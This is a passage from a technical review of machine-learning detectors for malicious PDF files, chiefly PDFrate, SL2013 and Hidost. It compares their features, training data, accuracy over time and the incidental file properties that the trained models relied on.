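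Šrndić and Laskov regard this as a deliberate choice of speed and simplicity over completeness. How much the lost completeness matters depends on the files. In *A Fast and Precise Malicious PDF Filter*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012) counted /JavaScript separately in readable parts of a file and in encoded streams. Only 10 percent of their malicious files had the keyword in readable form, compared with 0.5 percent of benign files. In encoded streams, the malicious files averaged 504 occurrences and the benign ones 1.3. A few files with thousands of scripts could account for much of that average, but a detector that reads only the raw bytes would evidently have missed most of the JavaScript in this collection. PDFrate's data must have been more favourable, because the counts of /JavaScript and /JS were among the most important features in its model.

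Keyword searches still miss content inside object streams. Stevens (2024), in *PDF Object Streams*, examines a phishing document with a web link inside one. A keyword search couldn't find the link's /URI entry, but a tool that unpacked the stream found both the entry and the address of the phishing site. Stevens recommends checking early for the name /ObjStm, which remains visible. However, this name is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary software uses object streams to save space.

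### The forest and its training data

PDFrate's features range from yes-or-no values to file sizes in bytes and dates in seconds. Decision trees handle this mixture easily because they don't need features on a common scale. With default settings on the training data, a random forest had an error rate of 0.19 percent, compared with 17 percent for an SVM and 27 percent for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. Smutz and Stavrou didn't tune the other two methods, so the comparison supports their choice of a forest but doesn't show that an SVM is unsuited to these features.

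The final forest has 1,000 trees, and the training algorithm tries 43 of the 202 features at each split, because Smutz and Stavrou found that these settings worked best. The usual defaults are 500 trees and the square root of the number of features, which would be 14.

They trained the forest on 10,000 PDFs from Contagio, a public collection of malware samples for researchers. Half were benign. Of the 5,000 malicious files, 4,802 were opportunistic, meaning attackers had spread them widely, mostly through websites, and the other 198 targeted particular people or organisations. If the forest classifies a file as malicious, a second forest classifies it as opportunistic or targeted.

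In ten-fold cross-validation on this collection, with a threshold of half the votes, the first forest detected 4,990 of the malicious files (99.8 percent) and wrongly flagged four of the benign ones (0.08 percent).

### Results on campus traffic

The test set contained 100,000 different PDFs from the web and email traffic of a large university. Most were captured over about six days, several months after the training collection was published. Smutz and Stavrou labeled the files by running five antivirus scanners repeatedly for about ten days, until new signatures stopped adding detections. No single scanner found all the malicious files. Twelve files were flagged by only one scanner, and a closer look showed that two of these were benign.

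The result was 286 opportunistic attacks. The researchers added 11 targeted attacks collected on the same network over about 18 months, for a total of 297 malicious and 99,703 benign files. At the default threshold of half the votes, PDFrate detected all 297 malicious files and wrongly flagged 243 benign ones, or 0.24 percent.

The table compares this result with those at higher thresholds:

| Share of votes required | Attacks detected, of 297 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
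|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 297 | 243 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 283 | 132 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 281 | 57 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 277 | 21 | 93% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, matters most to the people who investigate the alarms. At the default threshold, nearly half of the alarms would be false. Requiring 80 percent of the votes would eliminate over nine-tenths of the false alarms but miss 20 attacks. Fourteen of those 20 received between 50 and 60 percent of the votes, so PDFrate's perfect score at the default threshold depended on files that barely passed it.

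The labels may also be wrong, because an attack that all five scanners missed would count as benign in this test. If PDFrate flagged it, it would appear as a false alarm, and if PDFrate didn't, nobody would notice the miss. This is a real possibility, since Laskov and Šrndić had found 52 malicious files among PDFs that no antivirus engine had flagged.

To check whether the campus attacks were copies of the training examples, Smutz and Stavrou counted files as one variant if the five scanners gave them the same combination of names. The 286 opportunistic attacks included 31 variants, six of which were also in the training set. The 11 targeted attacks included nine variants, one of which was in the training set. PDFrate therefore recognised 33 variants that were not in its training set, which is good evidence that the features carry over to new files.

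But 40 variants are a much smaller sample than 297 files. Even if all 40 were independent, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7 percent, and some may not have been independent. Two of the targeted attacks came from different attackers and carried different malware, yet had very similar structure and metadata. Smutz and Stavrou concluded that both attackers had used the same document template. PDFrate's features can detect this kind of similarity very well, but it comes from the template rather than the attack.

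The second forest was also accurate, though few targeted files were available. At the default threshold it classified all 11 correctly and labelled three of the 286 opportunistic attacks as targeted. PDFrate's public website later offered three models. According to Šrndić and Laskov, one was trained on Contagio, one presumably on the campus files, and one on documents that users had submitted and rated.

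### Counting keywords with PDFiD

Several other researchers used keyword counts at about the same time. Many of their features come from PDFiD, a free tool by the security researcher Didier Stevens. Stevens explains in *PDF Tools* that it scans a file for 18 words and counts how often each occurs. The words include obj, stream, xref, /Page, /JS, /OpenAction and /Launch, a keyword that can start another program. PDFiD counts disguised spellings separately.

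PDFiD is meant to help an analyst decide which documents deserve a closer look. Stevens deliberately didn't write a parser, because a complete PDF parser is so complex that it would probably have security flaws that a malicious file could exploit. The simplicity causes problems similar to PDFrate's. Old versions of objects inflate the counts, and PDFiD will treat a plain text file as a PDF if it begins with the right header.

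*A Pattern Recognition System for Malicious PDF Files Detection* (Maiorca, Giacinto and Corona, 2012) describes Malware Slayer, a detector that learns from PDFiD's output. PDFiD can list every name in a document, not just the standard ones, and Malware Slayer selects its keywords from this larger list. It uses clustering to divide the names in the malicious training files into frequent and infrequent ones, does the same for the benign files, and keeps the names that are frequent in either class. Its features are the number of times each selected name occurs in a document, and a random forest uses these counts to classify the file.

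With the keywords /JS, /JavaScript, /OpenAction, /Page, /Font and /Author, the toy file's vector would be (1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1). The last value is the number of /Author entries, whatever they contain, so the vector would be the same if the author's name had 300 letters instead of three. But PDFrate's author_len would rise from 3 to 300, and the file size and relative positions would also change.

A keyword count records only how often a name occurs. PDFrate includes such counts, but it also measures the text next to some names, the distances between markers, their positions in the file, the dimensions of pages and images, and the agreement between repeated values. Only 22 of the 135 features in the technical report are keyword counts. Malware Slayer takes its vocabulary from the training data, so retraining can add a name that nobody had thought suspicious, while PDFrate's designers would have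 to write a new pattern for it. For instance, none of the 135 features counts /Launch or /RichMedia (embedded Flash), although both are on PDFiD's standard list.

Both methods ignore the relationships between keywords. The toy file's script runs because its /JS entry is part of the action under /OpenAction. If the same /JS entry were in an object that nothing referred to, the script would never run, but the keyword counts would be the same.

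### Detectors that decode before they count

Other keyword-based detectors unpacked the file's streams first, so they could find names that PDFiD and PDFrate would miss. In the master's thesis *Detecting malicious PDF documents*, Kittilsen (2011) started with 18 features based on PDFiD and on work by Paul Baccas of the security company Sophos. Automatic selection reduced them to seven with almost no loss of accuracy. Kittilsen then put back some features for well-known attack methods and settled on 11. In cross-validation, an SVM with these 11 features missed 83 of 16,280 malicious files and wrongly flagged 21 of 7,454 benign ones, a detection rate of 99.5 percent and a false positive rate of 0.28 percent. These rates are close to PDFrate's, though measured on different files, and the SVM used about a twentieth as many features.

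The SVM did less well in a small test on newer exploits, detecting five of nine. All four it missed were aimed at programs other than Adobe Reader. Removing the count of interactive forms, /AcroForm, would have left only one miss, but it made the results on the main collection worse. Nine files are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the misses show that a model's errors on new attacks can depend on a single keyword.

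Kittilsen also compared the new collection with Baccas's figures. Among Baccas's files with unequal numbers of stream and endstream markers, 69 percent were malicious. In Kittilsen's collection the figure was only 21 percent, although 69 percent of all the files in it were malicious, so a mismatch there made a file more likely to be benign. Kittilsen suspected that the difference came from how the collections were put together. PDFrate uses the same mismatch as a feature, count_stream_diff, so a model trained on one collection could misclassify files from another.

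Xu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks wanted a fast filter that could discard most benign files before a slower system examined the rest. Their parser decoded most types of stream. Besides keyword counts, they used signs of damage, such as a malformed cross-reference table, and unusual combinations of encoding methods. They also looked for calls to specific JavaScript functions, including two with known vulnerabilities, the kind of feature that PDFrate's designers avoided.

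Their linear model missed 1 percent of malicious files but wrongly flagged 11.4 percent of benign ones. It would be unusable for final verdicts, but it would still keep almost nine-tenths of the benign files from reaching the slower system. Some of the differences they found had little to do with attacks. DCTDecode, the method normally used to store photographs, appeared in 43 percent of benign files and 2 percent of malicious ones, presumably because attackers had no reason to include pictures.

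Cross and Munson (2011), in *Deep PDF Parsing to Extract Features for Detecting Embedded Malware*, parsed documents the most thoroughly. They modified MuPDF, an open-source PDF reader, to record 22 features as it processed a document. Most are counts of pages and keywords, but one records whether the reader had to repair the file. Several combine keywords with their context, such as whether JavaScript runs when the document opens. Unlike a plain keyword count, these features can distinguish an active script from an unused /JS entry.

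An ensemble of decision trees trained on these features found slightly less than half of the malicious files with no false alarms, and false alarms increased rapidly when Cross and Munson lowered the threshold. Their collection included only 87 malicious files, about half of which were available for training at a time, so the result is weak evidence of how good the features were. Many of the malicious documents ran JavaScript on opening and none of the benign ones did, but the trained models made little use of that difference, and Cross and Munson couldn't explain why.

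## Paths through the object tree: SL2013 and Hidost

The detector Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013 uses paths through the document's objects as features, so it keeps the relationships between keywords, which are lost in plain counts. It ignores the script itself and the text and images on the pages.

The 2013 paper calls its method StrPath when comparing it with other detectors. Šrndić and Laskov (2016), in *Hidost*, renamed it SL2013 and extended it into a new detector, Hidost. Other researchers often confuse the two. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes Hidost as an SVM with 6,087 features, which is SL2013, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, also attribute the 6,087 paths to Hidost. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) distinguishes them and gives Hidost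 961 features. The number of features is usually the quickest way to tell which detector a study tested.

### What counts as a path

A structural path is the sequence of names that leads from the Catalog to a leaf, which is an object with a single value, such as a number, a string or a name. In the toy file, the Catalog's /Pages entry leads to object 2, whose /Count entry holds the number 2, so the document has the path /Pages/Count. Array elements have positions instead of names, so they add nothing to a path. Both pages are in the /Kids array, so the type of each has the same path, /Pages/Kids/Type. The bag of paths is the unordered collection of a document's structural paths, with the number of times each occurs.

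A path doesn't include the value at its end, so the toy file would still have the path /OpenAction/JS if its script exploited a flaw in Reader instead of showing a greeting.

SL2013 captures some information about how a script is stored. Its search continues into a stream's dictionary, as the 2013 paper's example path /Pages/Kids/Contents/Length indicates. If the toy file kept its script in a compressed stream, it should therefore have paths such as /OpenAction/JS/Length and /OpenAction/JS/Filter. Liu and colleagues consider this difference informative because malicious scripts are typically in streams, while simple benign ones may be written directly into the action.

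### Extracting the paths

Šrndić and Laskov wanted their extraction method to count every path exactly, produce the same paths for any two files with the same logical structure, and choose the most meaningful path when several led to the same object. They used Poppler, the library that PJScan's extractor also used, to parse each file and unpack its object streams.

The search starts at the Catalog and proceeds breadth first, examining everything one step away before anything two steps away. It takes the keys within each dictionary in a fixed order, which is alphabetical in Hidost. It also records the objects it has reached and goes no further when a reference leads to one of them again.

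For the toy file, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Object examined | Paths recorded | Still to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catalog (object 1) | /Type | action under /OpenAction, object 2 |
| 2 | Action under /OpenAction | /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S | object 2 |
| 3 | Object 2 | /Pages/Count, /Pages/Type | /Kids array |
| 4 | /Kids array | none | objects 3 and 4 |
| 5 | Object 3 | /Pages/Kids/Type | object 4 |
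| 6 | Object 4 | /Pages/Kids/Type | nothing |

This gives seven leaves but only six distinct paths, since /Pages/Kids/Type occurs twice. In steps 5 and 6, the search also reaches the pages' /Parent entries, which point back to object 2. It has already visited that object, so it does not follow them. Otherwise it would keep finding longer paths, such as /Pages/Kids/Parent/Kids/Parent, without end.

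Published descriptions differ slightly on what to record at such a point. The 2013 paper only says that the search backtracks. In the 2016 version, the reference counts as a leaf, which would give the toy file a seventh path, /Pages/Kids/Parent, with a count of two. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), which reuses Hidost's features, describes them as covering every object along a path, not only the leaves. That would explain why the 2013 paper's examples include /OpenAction and /Pages/Kids, which normally lead to a dictionary and an array.

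Because the search is breadth-first, each object is named by its shortest route from the Catalog. Object 2 is at /Pages, one step away, and Šrndić argues that this name is more meaningful than /Pages/Kids/Parent, which leads to the same object. According to the 2013 paper, the only evidence for preferring short routes in general was the designers' experience that the results made sense.

The fixed order of keys matters when two routes are equally long. Many documents have an /OpenAction that jumps to a page instead of running a script, with the page given under /D. The first page is then as close to the Catalog through /OpenAction/D as through /Pages/Kids. Since O comes before P, the search reaches the page through /OpenAction/D and records its properties there. This presumably explains another of the paper's examples, /OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet, which describes a page's resources and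 has little to do with the action. Every document built this way gets the same odd path. If the search followed the order of keys in the file, two documents with the same structure could have different paths.

### What the search ignores

Because the search follows references, many changes that alter PDFrate's features don't affect it. Moving the toy file's objects into a compressed object stream, rearranging them or adding comments between them would leave all six paths unchanged. Replaced objects that remain in the file inflate PDFrate's counts but don't change the bag of paths.

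The search also misses /Author and /Producer, because the information dictionary can't be reached from the Catalog. SL2013 therefore has no equivalent of the character counts that PDFrate takes from these fields. The Catalog does refer to newer XML metadata, under /Metadata, but SL2013 can record only that it is present.

Like PJScan, SL2013 depends on its parser, and if Poppler can't open a file, there are no paths to classify. Liu and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of Hidost and similar detectors, because exploits often involve malformed files that a PDF reader will still process. They cite tests by Carmony and colleagues in which every parser failed on hundreds of malicious samples. Šrndić and Laskov had already answered this kind of objection by noting that any robust parser would do. A PDF reader could run the detector on its own parser's output, so that both would work from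 the same parse.

### Three ways to turn paths into numbers

Šrndić and Laskov tried three versions of the feature vector. The count version uses the number of times each path occurs. The frequency version divides that number by the total number of paths in the document, and the binary version records only whether the path occurs at all. For the toy file they give:

| Path | Count | Frequency | Binary |
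|---|---|---|---|
| /OpenAction/JS | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/S | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| /Pages/Count | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| /Pages/Kids/Type | 2 | 2/7 | 1 |
| /Pages/Type | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| /Type | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |

If the document had 100 pages instead of two, the count for /Pages/Kids/Type would rise to 100. The frequency of /OpenAction/JS would fall from 1/7 to 1/105, even though the script and its action hadn't changed. The binary vector would stay the same.

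The designers chose the binary version because it was slightly more accurate in their tests, though they didn't publish the figures. It may have done better partly because it isn't sensitive to a document's length. But SL2013 therefore can't distinguish a file with one embedded script from a file with 500 at the same path.

### From nine million paths to 6,087

The full collection of files contained more than nine million distinct paths. About two-thirds of them occurred in only one file, according to the 2016 paper. Most of this variety has little meaning. The format lets software choose its own names for fonts and other resources, so one document has /Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F1 and another has /Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F42. Long lists also create long paths. In an outline, for example, each bookmark points to the next.

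To keep the computation manageable, Šrndić and Laskov used only the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Each document becomes a vector with a 1 for each selected path it contains and a 0 for each it lacks. A missing path can therefore also count as evidence, but paths that weren't selected have no effect on the vector. If the selected paths were /Metadata, /Names/JavaScript, /OpenAction/JS, /Pages/Count and /Type, the toy file would be (0, 0, 1, 1, 1).

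This selection doesn't use the labels. Šrndić and Laskov avoided the common method of keeping the features that best separate malicious from benign files because they thought it would tie the features too closely to one dataset. It would also give attackers a list of benign features to add to their files.

The threshold favours the structure of ordinary documents, because the collection had about seven benign files for every malicious one. A path that occurred in 1 percent of the malicious files and in no benign file would be excluded, because that is only about 820 files, while a path in 0.2 percent of the benign files would be included. The list may therefore omit signs of rare attacks. Liu and colleagues also object that using only a fraction of the paths may lose part of their meaning.

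Like Malware Slayer, SL2013 takes its vocabulary from the data, so a newly popular PDF feature would enter the list at the next selection.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

The collection comprised about 660,000 files, far more than in the earlier studies. The malicious files and most of the benign ones came from VirusTotal. The other 90,834 benign files came from 1,000 Google searches that specified only a range of dates, which Šrndić and Laskov hoped would give a fair sample of ordinary PDFs on the web. (The paper's list of datasets prints 90,384, but its results add up to 90,834, the figure in Šrndić's dissertation.)

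Šrndić and Laskov trained an SVM with an RBF kernel and a single decision tree. The first three tests in the table used five-fold cross-validation. In the fourth, they applied the models from the first test to malicious files about two months newer.

| Test | Malicious files | Detected, SVM | Detected, tree | Benign files | False alarms, SVM | False alarms, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign files from Google | 38,207 | 99.88% | 99.73% | 90,834 | 10 | 51 |
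| Benign files from VirusTotal | 38,207 | 99.88% | 99.77% | 79,200 | 27 | 68 |
| Only files with scripts | 30,157 | 99.97% | 99.91% | 906 | 12 | 14 |
| Newer malicious files | 11,409 | 95.3% | 93.6% | none | – | – |

Ten false alarms among 90,834 files is a false positive rate of 0.011 percent. The introduction to the 2013 paper gives it as 0.0001 percent, apparently because a percent sign was added to the fraction 0.0001. A mail gateway that handles 100,000 benign PDFs a day would have about 11 false alarms daily, rather than the one every ten days that the printed figure implies.

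The third test used only the files from which PJScan could extract a script. Only 1 percent of the Google files had such a script, compared with 79 percent of the malicious ones, so a rule that flagged every file with an extractable script would have found 79 percent of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1 percent. SL2013 did far better on both measures in the ordinary tests, so its paths must contain much more information than the presence of JavaScript alone. But in the third test, where every file had a script, the SVM's false positive rate was 1.3 percent, a problem the ordinary results did not show. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the shortage of benign examples, which made up less than 3 percent of the training data for that test. PJScan had raised only one false alarm on these files, though it missed far more of the attacks.

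SL2013 also detected more of the malicious files than any of the 43 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, 30 of which missed at least 15 percent. The engines were at a disadvantage because VirusTotal only uses them to scan files, but they couldn't raise false alarms because the labels came from their own verdicts. SL2013 learned from labels that combined all the engines' verdicts, so it is less surprising that it matched those labels better than any single engine did.

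No such comparison exists with PDFrate or Malware Slayer on these files. Šrndić explains that, among the other detectors, only PJScan's source code was available. The 2013 paper quotes Malware Slayer's published results, a detection rate of 99.55 percent and a false positive rate of 2.51 percent, but these come from a different, smaller collection.

Parsing the whole structure was fast. On a computer with four processor cores, SL2013 took an average of 28 milliseconds per file, including training and classification, compared with 23 for PJScan. It spent nearly all of that time extracting the paths. Once the paths were extracted, training the SVM on about 129,000 files took 83 seconds, so frequent retraining was practical. Training the decision tree took 391 seconds.

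### Accuracy over time

The fourth test in the table shows how well SL2013 detects newer malware. In cross-validation, where all the malicious files came from the same 18 days in March 2012, the SVM missed 0.12 percent of them. It missed 4.7 percent of the malicious files from late May and June, a rate about 40 times as high.

A detection rate of 95 percent after two months is still high. Šrndić suggests that attackers had little reason to change the structure of their files, because nobody was using SL2013 commercially. They needed to get past antivirus signatures, which they could do by changing bytes without changing the objects. If that is right, file structure might have changed faster if the detector had been widely used.

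The last experiment simulated regular use. Šrndić and Laskov collected 32,526 malicious and 407,037 benign files from VirusTotal over 14 weeks, from July to October 2012. In each of the final ten weeks, they trained a new SVM on files from the previous four weeks and tested it on that week's files.

SL2013 detected 87.1 percent of the malicious files over the ten weeks, and the best antivirus engine detected 92.8 percent. SL2013 was ahead in seven weeks and level in one, so two bad weeks in October account for its lower total. In the first, it missed a large batch of files with identical structure. In the second, more than 900 of the submitted files wouldn't open in Poppler. The researchers didn't investigate whether these were harmless damaged files that antivirus engines had flagged or real attacks that Poppler couldn't handle.

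The false positive rate was 0.066 percent, about twice the rate for benign VirusTotal files in the second test and six times the rate for the Google files, although the paper describes it as similar to the laboratory results.

The experiment may have been slightly easier than real use in two ways. According to the 2013 paper, the list of paths was rebuilt every week from the training files, but the 2016 paper says that SL2013 selected its paths once, in hindsight, from the whole dataset. If so, the selection used information about which paths would become common later, though this probably helped only a little because it ignored labels. The experiment also assumed that reliable labels for last week's files would be ready in time for training. Šrndić cites a study by Miller and colleagues in which detection fell significantly when models could use only the labels that existed at the time of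 training.

### What Hidost changed

Hidost keeps SL2013's basic approach. Its most important change for PDFs is that it merges paths with the same purpose, which Šrndić and Laskov call structural path consolidation. They wrote 19 search-and-replace rules after studying the paths in their data. Some rules replace a name that software can choose freely with the placeholder Name. Others remove steps that merely reflect the length or depth of a list:

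| Original paths | Merged path |
|---|---|
| /Pages/Kids/Resources and /Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources | /Pages/Resources |
| /Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F1 and .../Font/F42 | /Pages/Resources/Font/Name |
| /Outlines/First/Title and /Outlines/First/Next/Title | /Outlines/Title |

(The last row applies the published rule for linked lists to the titles of a document's first two bookmarks.)

Merging also removes some real distinctions. The same rules change the toy file's /Pages/Kids/Type, which gives the type of a single page, to /Pages/Type, which gives the type of the object that lists the pages.

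Hidost's rules were partly motivated by security. SL2013 ignores any path that isn't on its list, so an attacker could hide something from it under an invented font name. Hidost would at least record it as a font. However, the rules cover only the kinds of names the designers anticipated, and the designers acknowledge that Hidost would still miss an arbitrary new name in the Catalog.

The second change is that Hidost uses some of the values at the ends of paths. It keeps numbers, counts true and false as 1 and 0, and replaces every string, name or other value with 1. If a path has several values, Hidost takes their median, and if the document lacks the path, the feature is zero:

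fᵢ = median of the values at path pᵢ, if the document contains pᵢ; otherwise fᵢ = 0.

For the toy file, /Pages/Count now has the value 2, and the other paths keep the value 1. A three-page version of the document would have a different vector in Hidost but the same one in SL2013. The script and the author's name still don't affect the vector.

Taking the median keeps a few extreme values from dominating, but the result can be hard to interpret. Šrndić gives the example of a document with two pages, one measuring 612 by 792 units and the other 333 by 444. PDF stores a page's size as the coordinates of two opposite corners, so the path for page sizes has eight values: 0, 0, 612, 792, 0, 0, 333 and 444. Their median is 166.5, which isn't a dimension of either page. The formula also makes a path whose value is zero look the same as a missing path.

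The Hidost experiments also use a random forest of 200 trees instead of the SVM, but Hidost does not require this classifier. The program that Srndic (2014) released extracts the structure of each file, counts the paths, keeps those that occur in at least 1,000 files and writes out the vectors. Users can then apply any learning algorithm to them.

### A smaller and more stable set of features

Because the detector selects its features from the data, the list of paths can change with each new selection. Šrndić and Laskov call this feature set drift. It makes models from different weeks hard to compare, and a model can't use a path that was added to the list after its training.

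The Hidost paper measured how much the set of features drifted over the ten-week PDF data, selecting paths again before each weekly training. Without merging similar paths, up to 9 percent of the features in a week were new during the first half of the experiment. Later, more features disappeared than were added, and in one week almost a fifth of the paths disappeared. With merging, well over 90 percent of the features stayed the same from each week to the next. Overall, merging cut the drift by about half.

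It also reduced the average number of features per training by 88 percent, from 10,412.5 to 1,237.4. The first figure is surprisingly high, since each training set contained only a fraction of the files behind SL2013's 6,087 paths and the threshold was still 1,000 files. This may be partly because Hidost records references to objects it has already visited, but neither paper discusses the difference.

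### Hidost's results on PDFs

To find out which change mattered for accuracy, Šrndić and Laskov repeated the ten-week experiment with four combinations: SL2013 with its original SVM, SL2013's paths with a random forest, Hidost with binary features, and Hidost with numeric features. The last three performed almost identically, so neither merging paths nor using numeric features noticeably affected detection. Replacing the SVM with a random forest fixed most of the problem in early October, even with the old features.

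They also compared the areas under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, so it doesn't depend on the detector's threshold. All four combinations scored above 0.99 in every week and never differed by more than 0.006. Even the SVM scored this high in its bad week, which suggests that the malicious files it missed still scored higher than nearly all benign ones and fell just short of the threshold.

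Over the ten weeks, Hidost detected more malicious PDFs than any antivirus engine on VirusTotal. The researchers collected the engines' verdicts after the experiment, so the engines could have updated their verdicts on files that someone had resubmitted. The other limits of the earlier comparison still apply, including labels that depend on the engines. For PDFs, the higher detection rate came mainly from the new learning algorithm, while the new features made the detector smaller and easier to maintain.

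### Extending the method to Flash

The numeric values were more useful for Flash files, which attackers were also using widely by then. A Flash (SWF) file is a sequence of tags, each with named fields. One tag might set the background colour, with separate fields for red, green and blue. Hidost treats the sequence as a tree, so the amount of red has the path /SetBackgroundColor/BackgroundColor/Red and a value such as 170. The format doesn't allow freely chosen names, so two merging rules were enough, and the designers could keep all 3,177 paths they found.

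Šrndić and Laskov tested this version on 38,326 benign and 2,490 malicious files that VirusTotal received between August 2013 and March 2014. The average accuracy was over 95 percent, but that means little because a detector that labeled every file benign would have been right 94 percent of the time. Hidost ranked fourth in the number of attacks detected, behind three antivirus engines.

One difficulty was a shortage of malicious examples. Keeping old malicious files in the training data, instead of discarding them after four periods, raised the detection rate by 5 to 10 percentage points in the early periods and by about 20 in the later ones, when few new attacks were arriving.

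Numeric features consistently did better than binary ones on Flash and reduced false positives by as much as half. Šrndić and Laskov suggest that this is because malicious Flash files mostly have the same paths as benign ones and differ in the values stored there. Malicious PDFs often use parts of the format that ordinary documents rarely need, so a list of the paths present is enough to distinguish them.

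## Which incidental properties the trained models relied on

PJScan's most heavily weighted 4-grams were patterns of ordinary code, such as a method call or an assignment to a variable. PDFrate and SL2013 examine much more of a document, and the papers describing them also list the features their trained models relied on most. Some of these features relate directly to the attack, but many others describe what else is in the file or what is missing from it.

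### PDFrate's ranking

Smutz and Stavrou ranked PDFrate's features by mean decrease in accuracy, a measure that random forests can compute during training. The algorithm tests each tree on the files left out of its training sample, then shuffles the values of one feature among those files and tests the tree again. If accuracy falls sharply, the tree depended on that feature. The measure doesn't show whether a high value is associated with malicious files or benign ones.

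The table sorts the 25 highest-ranked features by what they reflect, with ranks in brackets.

| What the features reflect | Features |
|---|---|
| Scripts | count_javascript (2), count_js (3) |
| Disguised names | count_filter_obs (20) |
| Text, pages and images | count_font (1), pos_box_max (5), image_totalpx (6), ratio_imagepx_size (15) |
| Metadata fields and dates | producer_len (7), creator_len (11), producer_oth (16), createdate_tz (17), title_len (19), title_lc (21), moddate_tz (24), producer_uc (25) |
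| How the file was put together | count_stream_diff (4), count_obj (8), pdfid0_mismatch (9), pos_eof_avg (10), pos_eof_max (12), len_stream_min (13), count_endobj (14), ref_min_id (18), pos_ref_avg (22), count_stream (23) |

Only the two script counts reflect something that most attacks need. Smutz and Stavrou point out that even JavaScript is often not strictly necessary, though it is usually the most practical way to trigger a flaw. The count of disguised names relates to hiding an attack. The other 22 features are largely incidental, because a flaw in Reader's JavaScript interface works the same way whatever the file's fonts, page sizes or producer name. But some scripts keep part of their code in a metadata field, and a few exploits need a font or an image.

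PDFrate's top feature, count_font, is mostly useful for identifying files with no /Font markers. A page normally needs a font to display text, so these files usually have no text to read, unless their fonts are inside compressed object streams.

The exact order of the features matters less than the general pattern. When Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt PDFrate from its 135 published features and almost the same training files, count_font came first again, followed by count_js, count_javascript and pos_box_max. But count_stream_diff and image_totalpx dropped out of the top ten, and the positions of the end-of-file markers moved up. If several features carry similar information, a forest can use any of them, so small differences in training shift the importance from one to another.

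### SL2013's paths

To interpret the results of their ten-week experiment, Šrndić and Laskov trained a linear SVM and sorted its weights. An SVM with an RBF kernel doesn't rank the paths, because the effect of each path depends on all the others. The ten examples below for each class apparently come from the linear model.

| Presence suggests a benign file | Presence suggests a malicious file |
|---|---|
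| /Metadata | /AcroForm/XFA |
| /Type | /Names/JavaScript |
| /Pages/Kids | /Names/EmbeddedFiles |
| /OpenAction/Contents | /Names/JavaScript/Names |
| /StructTreeRoot/RoleMap | /Pages/Kids/Type |
| /Pages/Kids/Contents/Length | /StructTreeRoot |
| /OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet | /OpenAction/Type |
| /OpenAction/D | /OpenAction/S |
| /Pages/Count | /OpenAction/JS |
| /PageLayout | /OpenAction |

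The paths in the malicious list are more directly related to the attack than the features in PDFrate's ranking. Seven of the ten paths lead to places where attackers put scripts, forms that can contain scripts, or embedded files. No single path is necessary, because a script can start from /OpenAction or from the list of named scripts. The other three are incidental. For example, /OpenAction/Type is an optional label, and the toy file's script runs without it.

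All ten benign-leaning paths are incidental to an attack, because a malicious file could contain metadata, a page count or a preferred page layout and still work.

Some entries make sense only in combination. /StructTreeRoot, where the description of a document's headings and paragraphs begins, counts toward a malicious classification, while /StructTreeRoot/RoleMap counts toward a benign one. A linear model adds the weights of all the paths it finds, so the first path pushes a file toward a malicious classification mainly when the second is missing. Similarly, /OpenAction counts toward a malicious classification, but a document that uses it to jump to a page also has paths that count toward a benign one, such as /OpenAction/D.

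Five of the harmless toy file's six paths are on these lists. /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S and /Pages/Kids/Type are associated with malicious files, and /Type and /Pages/Count with benign ones. The paper doesn't give the weights, so it's unclear how the model would classify the file.

### Why malicious files looked different

An attacker who delivers a malicious PDF through a website has no reason to add text or pictures, because the exploit can run as soon as the browser opens the file. Šrndić and Laskov list PDFrate's measurements for one malicious file from Contagio. It is 2,726 bytes long and has three /JavaScript markers, but no fonts, images, /Page markers, author or creation date. It also has 14 markers for the start of an object and only 11 for the end.

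The explanation given for the paths that SL2013 associated with benign files is similar. Attackers leave out metadata to keep files small and don't set the document to open at a particular page. Their files are also often malformed, so even basic entries such as /Type and /Pages/Count may be missing.

Smutz and Stavrou attribute the similarities among malicious files to necessity, convenience, convention and ambivalence. Only necessity ties a property to the attack. Properties that arise from the other three causes can be just as useful to a classifier as long as attackers keep their habits.

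Reuse of the same material makes these habits more common in the data. Smutz and Stavrou counted only 812 variants among the 4,802 opportunistic attacks in PDFrate's training set, an average of about six files per variant, and 186 among the 198 targeted attacks. Because so many of the opportunistic files are closely related, a model scores better in cross-validation if it learns the quirks of a widely used toolkit.

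The definition of a malicious file also affected what the models learned. Smutz and Stavrou counted a PDF as malicious only if it exploited a software flaw and ran malicious code. A letter asking the reader to wire money, or a document with a link to a malicious website, counted as benign. Such documents need readable text to deceive anyone, so if they had been in the malicious class, missing fonts would probably have been a weaker sign of a malicious file.

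Another possible cause is that malicious and benign files often came from different sources. In SL2013's main laboratory test, the malicious files were VirusTotal uploads from 18 days, while the Google searches for benign files covered more than five years. A model could rely on any difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to malice. This explains little of SL2013's result, however, because the SVM did almost as well when the benign files also came from VirusTotal and from the same 18 days.

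### One exploit in two packages

The two malicious files described in the section on PDFrate show how much a score can depend on packaging. Both exploited the flaw catalogued as CVE-2009-4324, but Smutz and Stavrou found that they differed in nearly every other respect:

| | Targeted file | Opportunistic file |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 MB | 2 KB |
| Delivery | Email attachment | Web traffic |
| Ordinary content | Two fonts and a news text | Almost none |
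| Script | Readable, in the opening action | Compressed and disguised, in the creator field |
| Malware | Encrypted inside the file | Downloaded by the exploit |
| Harmless document to show the victim | Included | None |
| Votes for malicious | 84.4% | 100% |
| Votes on the type of attack | 80% targeted | 100% opportunistic |

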